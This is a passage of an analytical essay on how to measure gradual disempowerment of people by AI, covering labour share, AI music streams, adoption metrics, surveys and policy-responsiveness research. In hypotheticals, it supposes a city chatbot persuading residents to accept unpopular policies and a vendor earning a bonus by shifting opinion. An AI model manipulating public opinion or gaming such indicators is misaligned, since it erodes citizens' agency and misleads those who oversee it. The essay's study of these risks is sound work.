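The second figure comes from an article by Common Dreams (2026), which then compares it with labour's historical share of GDP, although the two have different denominators. The third comes from the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). It is the only one of the four just below half, which made it newsworthy. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reported this as the first fall below half since 1929, but the records only begin in 1929. All four figures are at or near record lows, so the choice of denominator hardly affects the direction of the trend, although it greatly affects the level.

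The choice of categories can change what an indicator appears to show. Long (2026) argues in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* that a lower wage share does not mean shareholders are taking the difference. Between early 2015 and early 2026, American wages and salaries grew 68% and after-tax corporate profits grew 113%. But dividends and interest payments grew only 52%, because companies kept most of the extra profit. Retained earnings grew 168%, and taxes on production and imports grew 87%.

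Long is right that income not paid as wages can go to many places, including the government. The point about retained earnings is less reassuring, because shareholders still own that money and it tends to raise the value of their shares. Retained earnings may even be the most worrying category for gradual disempowerment, since a company that reinvests its profits in automation could grow for years while passing less of its income to workers or owners. Long's figures don't show that companies spent the money this way, but researchers could find out by tracking what the companies bought with it.

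AI's share of music depends heavily on whether one counts uploads or streams. The streaming service Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, typically because someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If 85% were still fraudulent, people listening to AI tracks would account for less than half a percent of all streams.

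Kulveit and colleagues are interested in culture that people widely consume, so AI's share of streams is a better measure than its share of uploads. However, the low share of streams partly reflects Deezer's policy of keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations, and may not hold on other services. The count also covers only fully AI-generated tracks, so a song with AI-written words and melody but a human singer would presumably count as human.

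Nobody publishes comparable figures for corporate decisions or unsupervised spending, and the same difficulty would arise there. Suppose the hypothetical city's AI system places 4,500 of the city's 5,000 orders a year without approval, at an average of $200 each. That is 90% of the orders but only $900,000 of the city's $90 million, or 1%. If the city counts an order as supervised whenever an official has approved the monthly budget, unsupervised spending falls to zero. Some of those orders may also be for printer paper, which the city's old software already reordered automatically.

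"Decisions made mainly by AI" needs an even more careful definition. A company's board signs the decision whether it relied on its own judgment or the AI's, and researchers can't tell from override rates whose judgment it was. They would have to test a sample of decisions, for example by randomly varying the AI's advice to see whether the decisions change. They would also have to decide which decisions are major, because AI could make 99% of a company's decisions while people still make all the important ones.

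### Adoption is not disempowerment

*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard for following gradual disempowerment. It collects metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, grouped into economic, cultural and social systems, and lists recent news about AI in government and business. These metrics could all rise whether human influence is rising or falling. The news list also depends on what journalists find interesting.

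*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to many proposed metrics on the grounds that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important, and many will be pleased that AI is doing so much valuable work. A nurse who could never program might use AI to build a tool that her hospital's software department had refused to build for years. She would have more power over her work, but a measure of AI's share of code would count her as completely dependent.

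The labour share can fall because self-employed people are earning more, which could be mistaken for disempowerment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cannot directly observe how much of a self-employed person's income is payment for work, so it assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If a programmer leaves her job, starts a one-person business with AI and triples her income, most of the gain will not count as labour income, so the labour share will fall even though she is richer and has no boss.

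Despite this objection, adoption figures are useful because they show where AI could be having an effect. If no council in a country uses AI to sort letters, then AI sorting is not what keeps night buses off their agendas. Where adoption is high, researchers still need to investigate whether AI is having an effect. People who never use AI can still depend on institutions that do, so low adoption by individuals does not prove safety.

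AI adoption rates don't measure how much control people keep over their work. Suppose two programmers in the city's web office both write all their code with AI, so each has an adoption rate of 100%. One decides what to build, tests it, and can explain why a page failed last week. The other pastes in whatever the assistant produces and asks it to explain any complaints. A researcher could tell them apart by asking each to make the website do something the assistant had advised against and seeing who succeeds.

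### What interviews can add

The same post suggests supplementing adoption metrics with social research, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular sector. It also lists people's own reports among the possible signs of disempowerment. *I started with a workplace question*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, raises the question of when effects on individuals add up to a loss of influence for institutions and society. The essay, which is linked to a study of 299 UK employees, suggests tracking how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people retain over those decisions.

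Interviews can reveal what usage records leave out. The hypothetical programmers could say whether they chose to use the assistant or their manager required it, what happened when someone refused its advice, and whether anyone still knew how to work without it. A researcher should also speak to people who have left, since those who most disliked the new arrangement may have left first.

But people cannot report influence they have not noticed, as the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues showed. Asking such people whether they feel in control would mostly measure their confidence. Questions about events, such as "When did you last get the system's settings changed, and how long did it take?", are more useful because researchers can check the answers against the records.

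Surveys are also too small to detect gradual change unless someone funds larger samples. With a random sample of 299 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. Two such surveys would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the true change were at least about 11 points. A decline of two points a year could therefore continue for five years before a yearly survey of this size would reliably detect it. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would require fewer participants but would miss newcomers, who may never have worked without AI.

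### How much influence did citizens have before AI?

The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the indicator closest to collective agency. One way to measure it is policy responsiveness, or how closely government policy follows what citizens want. Political scientists studied this for decades before AI became a concern, so their work provides a baseline, although they disagree about what it shows.

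In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favoured a specific change in US policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with average incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also scored the positions of powerful interest groups and checked whether the government had adopted the change within four years.

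Gilens and Page first analyzed each group's preferences separately, then all three together. The figures below are the approximate increase in a policy's chance of adoption from the lowest to the highest level of support, with 1 meaning 100 percentage points.

| Whose preferences | Considered separately | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
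| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to have plenty of influence when their preferences are analysed alone, but that influence almost disappears once the analysis accounts for what affluent citizens and interest groups want. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens often got the policies they favoured, but mainly because affluent people favoured them too. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. It also changed policy less often than the public wanted, adopting only about 43% of the changes that 80% of the public favoured.

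Like Dahl's chameleon senator, average citizens who agree with the affluent will appear to win whenever the affluent win.

### The dispute over the study

The main difficulty is that average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. Their preferences correlated at 0.78 across the questions. When two groups agree this closely, it is hard to tell statistically which one the government is following, and small errors in measuring opinion can cause one group's influence to be attributed to the other. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the test tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin.

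In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) looked at the questions on which the majority of affluent people disagreed with the majority of middle-class people. There were only 185, about a tenth of the total. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few cases. People on low incomes did worse, and policies that only they supported passed about 19% of the time.

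Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that if average and affluent people rank policies in much the same order, a government that listens only to the affluent will still give average people roughly what they want. That may be good enough for someone who cares only about results, but it is less comforting for anyone who cares about control, because the arrangement would stop working for average people as soon as the two groups' wishes diverged.

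Gilens and Page can reasonably object that counting wins treats a policy that 51% of affluent people support the same as one that 90% support, whereas their own analysis uses the strength of support. Their study may also miss the influence of the very rich, because people at the 90th income percentile are more often comfortable professionals than billionaires. The critics have nevertheless weakened the popular conclusion that average Americans have no influence. The evidence is consistent with anything from very little influence to a good deal, and it is strongest for the claim that the poorest people have the least.

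Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite the study and conclude that AI would not be creating this inequality, since organised and wealthy groups already had more influence than others, but could make it worse. If researchers find in 2030 that average opinion has little influence on policy, they will need to show that it used to have more before they can attribute this to AI.

The study also suggests that average citizens' influence may be a poor warning signal. If the true figure was already close to 0.03, it can hardly fall further. The figures for elites and interest groups could fall much more, so researchers should track all three. A loss of influence by average citizens alongside a gain by elites looks like rule by a human elite. If policy comes to depend less on what any of these groups wants, gradual disempowerment becomes more plausible. AI would still be only one possible cause, since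 the three groups' preferences together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes to begin with.

Such a change would take a long time to detect. If policy matched majority opinion on 60% of questions before governments adopted AI and on 55% afterwards, researchers would need about 1,500 questions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. Gilens and Page's 1,779 questions covered more than two decades, and each outcome took up to four years to settle. Researchers could get results sooner by pooling data from a country's cities, but city councils decide different issues from national governments.

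### When opinion follows policy

Measures of policy responsiveness have a more serious problem if AI influences what people want. Policy and public opinion can converge because the government does what people ask, or because people come to want what the government is doing. A researcher who measures only how closely they match would count either case as an improvement.

Suppose that in two cities, policy matches majority opinion on six of ten issues. In the first city, the council changes three unpopular policies. In the second, the council changes nothing, but a chatbot trained on its reports persuades residents to accept three of the unpopular policies.

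| Issues on which policy matches majority opinion | Hypothetical city that changes its policies | Hypothetical city whose chatbot changes opinion |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Now | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Current policy against starting opinion | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Starting policy against current opinion | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Both cities appear to have become more democratic. The last two rows distinguish them by showing whether policy moved towards opinion or opinion towards policy. Calculating these rows requires a survey from before the chatbot arrived. If one AI model both drafts the policies and talks to the residents, policy and opinion could move together towards whatever the model tends to recommend. The current match would then be high, while the values in both of the last two rows could be low.

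Residents of the second city may have good reasons for changing their minds. For example, they may have learned that an unpopular parking charge pays for the library. Researchers can check this by correcting what the chatbot got wrong or left out. Without that check, high responsiveness is no more reassuring than high user approval.

Low responsiveness can be harmless too. A court may protect an unpopular minority, a council may refuse a tax cut it cannot afford, or opinion may change faster than a council can act. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define collective self-determination as a society's ability both to form shared judgments about common problems and to act on them through accountable institutions. Policy responsiveness concerns the ability to act. It is very weak evidence of the ability to form shared judgments, so a society whose beliefs were thoroughly distorted could score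 very well.

Counts of participation have a similar weakness. Officials have often treated a long, well-argued comment as a sign that its author cares and knows about the subject. Once anyone can produce such a comment with AI, its length and quality are much weaker evidence of effort or knowledge, even if a verified person sent it. The hypothetical council might report record public engagement while knowing less than before about which issues residents care about enough to spend an evening on.

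Elections offer a better test because they can change who decides. When a candidate who supported a night bus narrowly wins or loses, the result is close to chance, so cities where such candidates won should otherwise be similar to cities where they lost. If both groups later spend the same amount on buses, it may not matter who wins. Both candidates may also have adopted the voters' preferred policy before the election, so researchers should check whether their platforms differed. If the platforms differed, and the spending gap between the two groups shrank as cities adopted AI drafting, that would be fairly strong evidence that votes were losing their effect.

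### When an indicator becomes a target

People have little reason to manipulate an indicator that nobody uses, but they have more once a government ties taxes, contracts or legal duties to it. If the hypothetical city paid its chatbot vendor a bonus whenever policy matched public opinion, the vendor could earn it by changing residents' minds, which might be cheaper than helping the council change its policies. This could happen even if nobody at the vendor intended it, because a city that kept whichever version of the chatbot produced the best match could select the most persuasive one.

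Thresholds can be gamed in simpler ways. A rule that people must make at least half of a company's major decisions would encourage managers to add signatures or split one human decision into several. The hypothetical city can make this harder by having someone other than the vendor collect the data, keeping the original records, and choosing at random which decisions to examine closely. It should also avoid rewarding anyone for an indicator they can change without giving people more control.

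| Indicator | What it records | Harmless explanation for a change | What would rule it out | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | Pay and benefits as a share of what businesses produce | Prices rise faster than pay, or employees start successful businesses | The share falls more in firms that adopt AI than in similar firms that do not, after allowing for prices and self-employment | Reclassify profits as executives' pay |
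| AI's share of output | Income credited to AI | AI adds new products without replacing people's work | People's work and bargaining power shrink in the same industries | Sell AI as part of another service, so that its income appears elsewhere |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | How often AI's judgment settles a matter | Managers delegate routine matters and can take them back | Managers cannot change the result or work without the system | Add human signatures, or redefine "major" |
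| Unsupervised AI spending | Money that AI systems spend without approval | Software reorders cheap supplies within a fixed budget | The system chooses what to buy, and staff cannot stop or reverse large purchases | Approve a large budget once and call every purchase supervised |
| AI's share of widely consumed culture | How much of people's reading, viewing or listening comes mainly from AI | People like the work and can easily find alternatives | Randomly offering people an equally visible human alternative changes what they choose | Buy fake streams, or credit AI work to a person |
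| Complexity of legislation | Length, cross-references and difficulty of the text | The law covers a complicated subject or adds protections | Legislators cannot predict how the law applies to ordinary cases, though they could with earlier laws on the same subject | Shorten the law and move the details into software or regulations |
| Match between policy and opinion | How often government does what majorities say they want | Government listens better, or people learn good reasons for a policy | Opinion moved towards policy, and moves back when people receive corrections and missing facts | Change opinion instead of policy, or choose easy survey questions |
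| AI adoption, such as AI's share of code | How much work people do with AI | People can do things they could not do before | Users cannot reject, change or replace what the AI produces | Relabel ordinary software as AI, or hide AI use |
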